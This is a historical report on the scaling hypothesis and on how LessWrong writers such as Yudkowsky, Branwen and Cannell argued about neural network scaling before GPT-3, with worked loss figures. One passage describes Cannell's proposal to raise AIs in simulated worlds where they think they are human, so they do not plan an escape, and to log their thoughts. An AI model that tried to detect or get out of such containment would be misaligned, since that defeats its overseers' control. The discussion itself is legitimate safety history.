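# Advocacy of and silence about neural network scaling on rationalist forums before GPT-3

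## What was the scaling hypothesis, and where was it argued?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when given enough parameters, data and computation. Versions of the idea go back decades, and for most of that time few AI researchers took it seriously. Before OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, a handful of writers argued for the hypothesis on LessWrong and related websites, whose readers had worried about dangerous AI since the 2000s. Most of those readers were unconvinced. Some people close to AI research avoided discussing it publicly because they feared that doing so would speed up dangerous work.

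### Parameters, compute and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, and these strengths, plus a few related numbers, are the network's parameters. They start random, and after each batch of examples a training program adjusts them slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. A language model is a network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

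Prediction loss measures how bad those probabilities are. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over text not used in training. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary would score about 10.8. A loss of 1.73 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 18%, roughly equivalent to choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

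Compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is usually measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second for one day. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates compute as about six operations per parameter for every token of training text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so by this estimate its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

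### The compute law, worked through

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, released their paper in January 2020. They trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, provided that the other two were not limiting performance. Details that researchers usually tune carefully mattered surprisingly little. For example, changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss.

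A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The curve is a power law, which looks like a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). Every tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by the same small percentage.

The GPT-3 paper itself, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, pushed the compute trend two orders of magnitude further and found at most a slight departure from it. The pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, used those results to work out where the curve was heading. With C for compute in petaflop/s-days, the formula is:

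loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

For GPT-3, C is 3,640, so the loss is 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048), or about 1.73. A thousand times more compute would lower the loss to about 1.24, a reduction of 28%, or about 10% for each tenfold increase.

Someone could have calculated nearly the same numbers before GPT-3 came out. The January fit by Kaplan and colleagues has an exponent of 0.050 and counts compute a little differently, and the same two inputs give 1.76 and 1.25. They also warned that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, includes a permanent floor in the formula and treats the formula as a local fit to data, with no guarantee that it holds outside the measured range. The figure of 1.24 was an extrapolation beyond that range.

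A more serious gap is that the formula gives only an average error over a mass of text and contains nothing about abilities. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about a woman eating ice cream. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random scores less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets the pronoun right, though any human reader would notice the mistake at once. The results in Brown and colleagues were uneven in a way that nobody could have predicted from a single loss figure. Other researchers had recently seen that doubling model size brought only a small gain on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, and concluded that more hardware was not the way forward. Given a few examples, GPT-3 scored 86.4% on that test, more than 18 points above the previous best, yet it struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from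 another. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did, and nobody who could say what a model at 1.24 would be able to do.

Branwen writes in the essay that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but this seems to be a mistake. The 3.3 is in bits (base-2 logarithms), while the 1.73 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. Converted to natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this helps the argument, because a drop of only a quarter came with a striking set of new abilities, and another thousandfold increase in compute was expected to bring a slightly bigger drop.

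### Strong and weak forms

Branwen uses "the strong scaling hypothesis" for the view that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks at once. The transformer, the architecture behind the GPT models, dates from 2017, and a believer in the strong form could think that no further major invention was necessary. On the weak form, general intelligence also takes enormous models, but people must still invent the right algorithms for its different parts, which are roughly like the parts of the brain, and then scale up each one. Branwen attributed the strong view to OpenAI and the weak one to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, though he was inferring both labs' views as an outsider.

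The reason to expect next-word prediction to lead to intelligence is that a model eventually runs out of easier ways to improve. Early in training it picks up letter frequencies, then spelling, then grammar. After that, avoiding the remaining errors takes some understanding, such as knowing whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can answer a question. A table of every sum that appears on the Internet would be huge, while a procedure for addition is compact, so with enough data and a big enough network, training should eventually lead the model to learn the procedure rather than memorise the sums.

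Branwen admitted that he had never found this argument fully convincing before the results came in. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that anyone could train such a model. There might not be enough text in the world, or the networks might never get past learning surface facts. A reader in 2015 could accept every step about prediction and still reasonably consider the argument a curiosity, like the algorithms that solve AI in theory but need a computer bigger than the universe.

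### Moravec's hardware argument

The part of the hypothesis about compute is much older than the part about text. Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford and later a well-known roboticist, argued for it in a May 1976 essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. Moravec (1976) assumed that the human brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to change state about once a millisecond, and calculated that the PDP-10, the computer AI laboratories typically used, was about a million times too weak. He drew an analogy to flight, writing that "With enough power anything will fly." He thought the shortage of computing power was distorting the whole field, since researchers were hunting for clever shortcuts that might not exist, and he expected falling prices to close the gap in about ten years.

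John McCarthy, Moravec's supervisor and one of the founders of AI, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy 1976) that current ideas might fall short even with a billion times more processing power, and that existing computers could probably reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He called it a fallacy to favour neural nets because animals have them, but allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. Decades later, in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy's position as the orthodoxy of the time, and his account of that position matches McCarthy's 1976 comments.

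The 1976 essay can hardly be called a statement of the scaling hypothesis, because Moravec expected people to reach human level by writing programs in high-level languages and did not consider training one big network on everything. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) comes closer. Moravec started from the retina, whose work a robot vision program could match with about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS. That is roughly a hundred times the 1976 estimate, and the ten-year deadline had long passed. Moravec attributed the delay to the machines AI researchers used, which stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 while computers in general improved enormously. He now expected cheap machines with the power of a brain in the 2020s. He also gave learning a much bigger role, noting that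 programs for reading printed text had begun with hand-made detectors for parts of letters and had ended up learning everything from examples.

In his 1998 paper, Moravec wrongly assumed that supercomputers were too valuable to spend on imitating a person, so AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. OpenAI didn't wait, and Branwen estimates that training GPT-3 cost around $5 million.

### The forums and MIRI

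Future forum writers encountered Moravec's forecast years before the forums existed. On 23 March 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom posted the paper's abstract to the Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists (Bostrom 1998, *ANNOUNCEMENT*). In an exchange with Moravec of the same date (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer. If it did, he pointed out, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. He meant this as a problem for the theory, though it somewhat resembles OpenAI's later business plan.

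Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, with Eliezer Yudkowsky as its other main writer. Yudkowsky's posts there became the core of LessWrong, a community site about clear reasoning that opened in 2009 and where AI risk was a regular topic. Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex brought in a wider readership from 2013, and the AI Alignment Forum gave researchers a more technical venue from 2018. This report calls these sites, and the blogs and Facebook groups around them, the rationalist forums. In 2000 Yudkowsky had also co-founded the nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff did mostly mathematical work on how to make a very capable AI safe, and many of them posted on the forums. In 2018 MIRI made its research closed by default, publishing a result only if someone decided it should be released, so its publications after that are a poor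 guide to what its staff believed.

OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018 with about 100 million parameters, and GPT-2 in February 2019 with 1.5 billion. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft then built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion, and GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion. According to Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 has the same design as GPT-2 apart from a change in how some layers use earlier text, so the two models differ almost entirely in scale.

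Judging what people on the forums got right means separating what they believed about neural networks from what they said in public. Expecting neural networks to be useful took little foresight by 2016, when they were already beating people at Go. Expecting scale to suffice for general intelligence was a much bolder prediction, and many people who admired the Go result rejected it. Saying so in public was a separate decision. Dario Amodei of OpenAI, for instance, made a version of the argument in a memo for colleagues. An insider, meaning someone with private knowledge of AI research or of safety organisations' internal views, might believe in scaling but keep quiet for fear of encouraging capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able rather than safer. Bostrom calls true information whose spread may cause harm an information hazard. In the old threads, an insider who kept quiet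 looks the same as someone who thought the idea was wrong or never considered it. Writing from the time can sometimes distinguish them. Later recollections are weaker evidence, because everyone who has spoken since May 2020 knows how GPT-3 turned out.

### The hypothesis in late 2026

Later evidence has strongly supported the hypothesis. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. (OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so they are not comparable with GPT-3's 1.73.) Cotra,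 Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

It is less clear how much of this counts as scaling. Some of the gain comes from better algorithms, and *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that many of these help only at large amounts of compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of scale and invention. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, also contributes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same prediction loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.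 That is a real problem for the view that a better text predictor would be enough, but much less of one for the strong form of the hypothesis as Branwen described it in 2020, since OpenAI's bet, on that account, already included simple reinforcement learning on top of very large networks.

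## What did LessWrong's founding writers think of neural networks?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose posts formed the core of early LessWrong, had a low opinion of neural networks. People still argue about what he was rejecting, because he made several independent claims that are easy to confuse. He doubted that neural networks were the way to general intelligence, thought their resemblance to the brain was a terrible reason to expect them to think, and thought nobody could make a powerful AI safe without understanding how it worked. Only the first of these claims has clearly turned out wrong.

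### Early views

In September 1998, a mailing list poster wrote that artificial neural networks were very simple yet already effective at some tasks, so one could expect memory, analogy and imagination to emerge from later ones. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* by describing two camps. Classical AI treats symbols as the basic units of computation and manipulates them with high-level rules. Connectionism, the neural network camp, holds that nobody can program intelligence explicitly.

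A few years later he had a theory of his own. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described intelligence as a "complex supersystem" of specialised processes that depend on one another, organised in five levels that run from code and the senses up through concepts and thoughts to deliberation. He placed this within the work of John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, evolutionary psychologists who think natural selection gave the mind many special-purpose mechanisms. If intelligence is like that, enlarging one simple network shouldn't get very far, because someone still has to supply the parts. (Jacob Cannell later attacked this modular picture of the brain on LessWrong.)

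### "Logical or Connectionist AI?"

Yudkowsky published his best-known post on the subject, "Logical or Connectionist AI?", on Overcoming Bias on 17 November 2008. He was tired of people asking him whether he built neural networks or expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules), as if these were the only kinds of AI.

Much of the post is a short history of neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957 multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and output yes or no depending on the sign of the total. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that such a device cannot learn exclusive-or, which means outputting yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A Perceptron with two inputs outputs yes when ax + by + c > 0, where x and y are each 0 or 1. To learn exclusive-or, it must output yes when either input is on alone, so a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, and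 no when both are off, so c ≤ 0. Adding the two "yes" conditions gives a + b + 2c > 0. Since c is not positive, a + b + c must also be above zero, so the Perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

Adding layers to a neural network helps only if the layers are nonlinear, because a stack of layers that only multiply and add is equivalent to a single layer. For years, researchers had no good way to work out which weights to change in a network with several nonlinear layers. Backpropagation solved this by working backwards from the error at the output, using calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would alter that error. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with the same basic method.

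Yudkowsky called backpropagation ridiculously simple and said he would have been astonished to learn that it took seventeen years to find. He also wrote that backpropagation works well in practice on a wide class of problems, and that a neural network involves deeper mathematics than a program that deduces that Socrates is mortal.

Yudkowsky criticized the way people promoted neural networks. They argued that because logical systems had failed to produce real AI, the opposite approach must be the answer. He replied that ten thousand failures don't show what will work, and that logic and neural networks are not opposites. Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities and can learn from data, are neither. He was impressed by a robot that learned to run in about a minute. It used roughly twenty artificial neurons, each with its own equation taken from biology, and its builders understood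 how the whole system worked.

He was much harsher about symbolic AI, writing that GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI") would never become generally intelligent, even on "a computer the size of the moon." He made no such prediction about neural networks in the post. He said they too had been failing for thirty years, but he didn't think this alone justified any conclusion.

Read on its own, the post mostly attacks a bad argument, and LessWrong's wiki summarised it that way too. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, reposted it in October 2012, the accompanying summary said that the two approaches were just two designs among many. The repost drew no comments. It came shortly after a neural network called AlexNet had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

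Yudkowsky was less careful in the comments under the original. Someone using the name Marvin Minsky argued that a network would need about as many layers as a picture had points to tell whether the picture showed one connected object or several. Yudkowsky replied that this would not surprise him much if true, and that he was "no fan of neurons", as his other posts might make clearer.

### The companion posts

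Yudkowsky's other posts make this clearer. In "Failure By Analogy", published the next day, he asked why anyone should compare a neural network to a human brain rather than an earthworm's. He wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that brains might work because of all the selection pressure that shaped them, and that being made of neurons might have little to do with it. In another post, he imagined someone building a network that is parallel and complicated like the brain, announcing that intelligence will now emerge, and watching nothing happen.

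This logic is valid, since two things that share one property need not share another, but Yudkowsky had picked the weakest version of the case for neural networks. A good answer to the earthworm question is that an earthworm's brain is tiny. Hans Moravec's argument, already decades old, depended on how much computing a brain does, so a critic can't refute it by pointing out that artificial neurons only look like real ones.

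Two of his examples have aged badly. In a 2007 parable, people who don't understand arithmetic try to build a machine that adds, and one of their silly ideas is to train a neural network to do sums without anyone knowing how it does them. GPT-3 learned to do small sums in more or less that way. In "Magical Categories" (2008), he mocked the idea of building a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. By 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combined a search procedure with a network trained on its own games, was playing superhuman chess. But he brought up chess to warn against expecting a simple word like "winning" to replace a programmer's work, and that warning doesn't depend on how good networks turned out to be at chess.

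A LessWrong commenter who revisited the arithmetic parable thought it only "sort of" predicted against deep learning (the modern use of networks with many layers). Plain networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, had not scaled well, and researchers had to find better structures. The commenter still faulted Yudkowsky somewhat, because the winning method was to take a general structure and make it enormous without learning much about the task.

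### Was safety the main objection?

In *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, posted in November, Bouchard (2023) asked LessWrong readers to help trace the change. Gwern Branwen, whose 2020 essay gave the scaling hypothesis its best-known statement, replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks could work. According to Branwen, Yudkowsky objected mainly that they were black boxes, and far harder to make safe than systems designed from the start to be mathematically tractable. Branwen added that Yudkowsky was wrong about the timing, as was nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at neural networks.

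"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky, is good evidence that he did hold this objection. He wrote that neural networks are opaque, that nobody can easily make them otherwise, and that their inventors had not been thinking about long-term safety. He wanted an AI that could rewrite itself repeatedly while keeping exactly the same goals, and he thought the most powerful techniques of the day were basically incompatible with that. In his nightmare scenario, the world ends up with mature, public techniques that are good enough to build a dangerous AI, while building a safe one would mean redoing thirty years of work.

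"Logical or Connectionist AI?" fits Branwen's reading much less well. In that post, Yudkowsky called a neural network more analysable than a symbolic program, because more of the real thinking happens on the chip, where he could look at it, and less in the head of the person typing in the symbols. He did have a safety objection, which he had put in writing by 2008, but he didn't argue in this post, his most famous on the subject, that neural networks were dangerous. The safety objection also doesn't explain why he made fun of people who hoped that intelligence would emerge from a network, since someone worried mainly about black boxes would be alarmed by that hope.

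One LessWrong commenter proposed asking, for each of the old quotations, whether Yudkowsky would have been more likely to write it if he expected neural networks to work or if he didn't. The commenter thought the quotations were plainly more likely if he didn't. Another replied that the networks of 2007 did not point to the modern ones, which needed further inventions, but conceded that the posts count against Yudkowsky's judgment of which research would succeed.

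The second commenter also suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of neural networks, he would probably have kept it out of his public writing because he doubted that anyone could align them. Yudkowsky did have views about withholding dangerous knowledge, but this is a weak explanation of these posts. He could have kept the idea quiet by not mentioning it, but he wrote about neural networks repeatedly and ridiculed the people who were excited about them. If he secretly agreed with them, he was being dishonest as well as drawing attention to the subject. The first commenter made this point too, and added that a standard way to get credit for a secret prediction is to publish a hash, a short code computed from the prediction's text, and reveal the text later so that anyone can check that the two match. Without something like that, there is no good reason to credit Yudkowsky with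 this foresight.

Branwen's point about timing is a better defence. He recalled that in 2008 even Jürgen Schmidhuber, who promoted his laboratory's work very energetically, had little more to show than a win in a contest for reading handwritten digits. Branwen thought only Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had avoided the general mistake about timing, and that Legg had been wrong about other important things.

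A reader countered with a lecture that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave at Google in 2007. Hinton trained a network to compress images of handwritten characters through smaller and smaller layers, down to a few dozen units, and then reconstruct the original images through larger ones. A small ordinary network could then learn to read the characters from those few dozen units. Most of the training needed no labels, so Hinton could use a great deal of data. In hindsight this looks like a clear hint of what was coming, but missing its significance was an ordinary mistake in 2008, when it was a method for reading handwriting.

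The strongest objection to Branwen's defence came from a commenter who had long favoured neural networks. The commenter wrote that saying Yudkowsky merely thought other approaches were safer doesn't help much if no other approach ever had a chance. This seems right, because planning to build a safe AI out of parts that people understand only makes sense if it can be finished before someone trains a dangerous one. The plan therefore relies on a prediction about how well neural networks will work.

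### From AlphaGo to GPT-4

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which relied heavily on neural networks, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. There is little evidence of how Yudkowsky reacted. One person who answered Bouchard had once heard a MIRI worker say that Yudkowsky was surprised by the match, and another dimly remembered him writing short comments about it at the time. Branwen believed that Yudkowsky remained sceptical that deep learning would progress from successes like AlphaGo to general intelligence.

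Yudkowsky still had doubts about scaling after GPT-3. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he argued that an architecture is likely to need a better replacement if it has trouble using more compute, and that the replacement would plausibly come before anyone could scale the old architecture up to general intelligence. This view is close to the weak form of the scaling hypothesis.

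Yudkowsky changed his mind after GPT-4. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that he used to tell people that stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to general intelligence. He added, "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. Transformers date from 2017, so he can't have been describing only what he thought in 2008. He had also expected the architecture behind the GPT models to stall before it reached GPT-4's level.

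In a TED talk the same year, he called modern AI systems "giant, inscrutable matrices" that nobody understands. His wild guess was that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Zero breakthroughs would mean the strong form of the scaling hypothesis was right, a possibility he now took seriously.

Branwen's account and the Fridman interview are partly compatible. Yudkowsky could have believed all along that some neural network would eventually work and still have been wrong about this kind. But calling this a mistake about timing understates it, because he also misjudged how much a known method would achieve.

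### The Facebook comments

In the question, Bouchard reported remembering that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group, sometime between 2014 and 2017, that deep learning's success was some evidence in its favour but that neural networks were still not the royal road to general intelligence. Bouchard thought Yudkowsky had also leaned towards symbolic AI, but remembered this less clearly.

By 2025 the caveat was missing from comments on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Bouchard wrote there that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky was still claiming that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to succeed. Another comment dated the exchange to about 2017 and said without qualification that Yudkowsky had expected symbolic AI to succeed instead. A forum user called the claim made up and quoted the 2008 line about a computer the size of the moon. Bouchard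 stood by the claim and suggested that Yudkowsky might have changed his mind after 2008 or distinguished symbolic AI from GOFAI. Someone else asked to see the original post and said that if it was real, it would count against Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster.

Bouchard then found the old comments. According to notices added to the EA Forum comments on 18 January 2026, Bouchard had misremembered important details of exchanges with Yudkowsky and with Rob Bensinger of MIRI from around 2016 to 2018. The notices included a request to treat the recollections as unreliable and a link to a write-up of the old comments.

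The correction removes the main support for the idea that Yudkowsky was backing symbolic AI in the mid-2010s, which was always hard to reconcile with the 2008 post. It doesn't show that he believed in deep learning in those years, and what he told Fridman suggests that he didn't. The correction also shows how an honest memory can go wrong. The part that Bouchard had called uncertain in 2023 was stated as fact two years later, and correcting it took a search through the old comments. Most memories of what people privately believed about scaling before GPT-3 are at least as old, and few can be checked against comments from the time.

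### Did the theory need to change?

Yudkowsky's change of mind about neural networks did little to change his conclusion about AI. Collier's *More Was Possible* (September 2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Collier credited Yudkowsky with admitting that he had been wrong about neural networks. But she complained that the core of MIRI's story had not changed, even though modern AI systems are completely different from the ones he imagined in 2008.

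Collier's best example is the book's emphasis on the fact that companies grow AI systems through training instead of crafting them by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to argue that AI will end up with strange values that nobody chose. Collier points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed people would craft AI by hand, but he reached the same conclusion because he thought the AI's values would warp as it rapidly improved itself. If that older argument works, it hardly matters how anyone builds the first version. And if growing an AI does matter, she thinks it might make strange values less likely, because today's models learn from human writing, which is full of human values.

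Collier also argues that the case for near-certain doom depends on a sudden leap in ability, whereas progress so far has been fast but has followed fairly predictable scaling laws. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't need such a leap, and she disagrees. She oversimplifies the old posts when she says their models were hand-coded, since much of "Logical or Connectionist AI?" is about networks that learn by backpropagation, but this doesn't affect her main point. A published reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, agrees that details matter but calls her review disappointing.

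A MIRI employee answered the same criticism on the EA Forum in late 2025, giving a personal understanding of Yudkowsky's views. On this account, Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build advanced AI and offered his guesses tentatively. His conclusion never depended on the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning. The employee compared this to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, where people can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. In the employee's view, deep learning if anything makes matters worse, because Yudkowsky had thought the problem was hard even for a machine whose every part its builders understood.

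The shrug is hard to find in the 2008 posts, though the employee may well have seen it in person later. The chess comparison is reasonable as far as it goes, since a wrong guess about architecture doesn't refute an argument about something else. But one reader objected that the employee was defending the mild claim that advanced AI will be hard to make safe, while the book says that it will almost certainly kill everyone. The reader argued that MIRI has to rely on details of how real systems work to get from the mild claim to the strong one, so its record of predicting those details is relevant.

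The employee also allowed that architecture matters if some designs can be made reliably safe and others can't. That is a very large exception for an organisation whose job was to find a way to make AI safe. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter depends on it, because he argued there that people could not use the leading techniques to build a safe AI without starting again. If he was wrong about neural networks, he could still be right that advanced AI is dangerous, but he couldn't know which kind of AI most needed safety research.

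## Who argued for scaling before 2018, and how did readers answer?

Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong member who read widely in neuroscience and machine learning, made the forum's most detailed argument for scaling. He thought that Yudkowsky's early posts relied on the wrong theory of the brain, and that a better theory pointed to large neural networks as the way to general intelligence. Many readers liked his main post, from the summer of 2015, but most of those who argued with him at length were unconvinced. Other people on the forums predicted AI from the falling price of hardware, but they didn't necessarily believe in scaling. Someone can expect cheap hardware to help AI research and still think that researchers have most of the software left to invent.

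### Raising an AI in a simulated world

Cannell's early posts were mainly about safety. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, Cannell (2010) suggested raising AIs in virtual worlds, where they would "believe they are humans and are rational in thinking so". Such an AI would have no good reason to think it was in a box, so it would be unlikely to plan an escape. Most people who worked on safety instead began with an AI that knows what it is and knows about the humans around it, and then looked for a decision rule that would stay friendly however much the AI rewrote itself.

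Five years later, Cannell recalled that readers had "downvoted into hell" a post of his from this period on the same idea. He blamed this partly on being new and posting in Main, the more prominent section of the site, and partly on readers' dislike of anything that mentioned theology. He had discussed giving the simulated AIs a belief in a creator. He may be right about the reasons, though authors rarely attribute a poor reception to the argument itself.

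In one discussion of Cannell's ideas, a reader described him as expecting strong AI to come from a circuit simulation of the human brain. Cannell answered that early AI would probably use many of the brain's principles without being an exact copy. His safety plan was about an AI's upbringing and would apply to a human-like mind of any size, and the argument about size came later.

### "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine"

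*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) began by contrasting two theories of the brain. In the first, evolved modularity, learning mostly adjusts special-purpose programs that people are born with. Tooby and Cosmides held this view, Yudkowsky had drawn on it, and Cannell thought LessWrong's founding posts were built on it. In the opposing theory, the brain starts with machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and people learn every important mental skill from experience.

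Cannell calls a brain or AI of this second type a universal learning machine. It starts with a prior (a bias about which internal programs to try first), a utility function that scores outcomes, and a general learning algorithm. Before it has any experience, the machine contains a small amount of code and a very large store of random noise. Cannell said this was an amalgam of other people's proposals, not a big new theory of his own.

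His best evidence came from animals and people whose senses were wired in unusual ways. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as normal ferrets. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which brain scans show they process largely in what is usually visual cortex. Blind people can also learn a primitive form of sight from a device that draws images on the tongue. Cannell argued that if the same tissue can do such different jobs, the data it receives must determine which job it does.

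Cannell also argued from the size of the genome, which can specify each connection in a worm's brain but not in a human one. He didn't put a number on this, but the human genome has about three billion letters worth two bits each, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), so there is roughly one bit for every 17,000 synapses. Evolution therefore has to build big regions by repeating a simple pattern, though a short genetic program could still give different regions different built-in tendencies.

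Cannell thought the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, coordinated all this general-purpose tissue. He compared them to a computer's central processor. His simplified model has N regions and N² possible routes between them, each with its own switch. If every switch could affect every other, the controller would need (N²)² connections, or 100 million for 100 regions. He thought this was feasible, and that the real controller would leave out most of those connections.

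Cannell then turned to AI. Neural networks had existed for decades but, in his words, "they didn't scale well" in the 1990s, and no theory then suggested they ever would. By 2015, networks trained with simple general algorithms on fast graphics processors (GPUs) held the records in image and speech recognition, and one had learned to play Atari games from the screen. Cannell took this as proof that simple architectures plus general learning were "a path (and perhaps the only viable path) to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but these results fell far short of proof. A reader pointed out that the Atari program could not plan more than a few frames ahead, and Cannell agreed that it had no general memory.

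If minds are mostly learned, an AI trained on human data should end up with a fairly human mind, and whoever controls its training determines the result. Cannell therefore returned to his proposal for virtual worlds. Developers would test new designs in simulated worlds that contained no computers, promote the ones that behaved well to more advanced simulations, and only then let them into the real world. Throughout, they would record the AIs' thoughts in searchable logs. Cannell admitted that someone would still have to work out how to give an AI good values.

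### How much of this was about scale?

The 2015 post contains much of the scaling hypothesis, though in pieces. Cannell wrote that a small universal learning machine is in theory as general as one the size of a planet, but that in practice "quantitative distinctions do matter, and can become effectively qualitative". He endorsed Robin Hanson's conclusion, from a debate with Yudkowsky, that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from learning and computing power, with new architectures adding little. He thought general AI might arrive around the time people could train networks with roughly the computing power of a brain. He wrote that this "could be surprisingly close, and may appear suddenly", since a single GPU could already run a network with 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections.

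A reader did the division. With about 150 trillion synapses in a brain and 10 billion on a GPU, matching a brain should take 15,000 GPUs, so why had Cannell said 1,000 elsewhere? He replied that biological synapses are noisy and redundant, and that computers can use smaller circuits because they run so much faster. He also called his figure for a single GPU an oversimplification and gave a better formula:

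B × operations per second = M × F × N

Here B is the efficiency of the software, M is the number of copies running, F is how many times a second each copy updates, and N is the number of connections in each copy. With B at about 1, a GPU doing a trillion operations per second could run 100 copies of a network with a billion connections, each updating ten times a second. A thousand GPUs could do the same for networks with a trillion connections. But he thought 10 trillion connections and 100 updates a second were more realistic for something like a brain, and this would take 100,000 GPUs, more than the biggest supercomputers of the time had. His claim that the hardware was nearly ready depended on the low end of this hundredfold range.

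The same reader asked how much trial and error the research would take. Cannell guessed that about 100 researchers had spent 40 years getting from the first neural networks to modern image recognition, each testing ten designs a year, or 40,000 tests in all. He multiplied by about 20 for general intelligence and rounded up to a million tests. Each test would last ten simulated years and use ten GPUs throughout, so the million tests would take 100 million GPU-years. At $1,000 per GPU-year, they would cost $100 billion.

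This estimate fits poorly with the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. Someone who thinks known methods only need to be scaled up has no reason to plan for a million experiments. By Cannell's figures, each experiment would take about 3 × 10^21 operations, a hundredth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. So he seems to have underestimated how big a single training run would need to be, and probably overestimated how many full-sized attempts it would take to get impressive results.

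Cannell also missed the training method that later worked. One commenter suggested that learning is basically compression, so an AI with a better general compressor than the brain's would learn more efficiently than people do. Cannell replied, "Compression is simple UL, which doesn't get you far", where UL is unsupervised learning, or learning from data without labels or rewards. He thought an effective learner had to be guided by what was useful to it, or it would waste effort on patterns that didn't matter. But predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same problem, because a model that gives the next token a probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits. Training GPT-3 to predict the next token was therefore training it to compress text.

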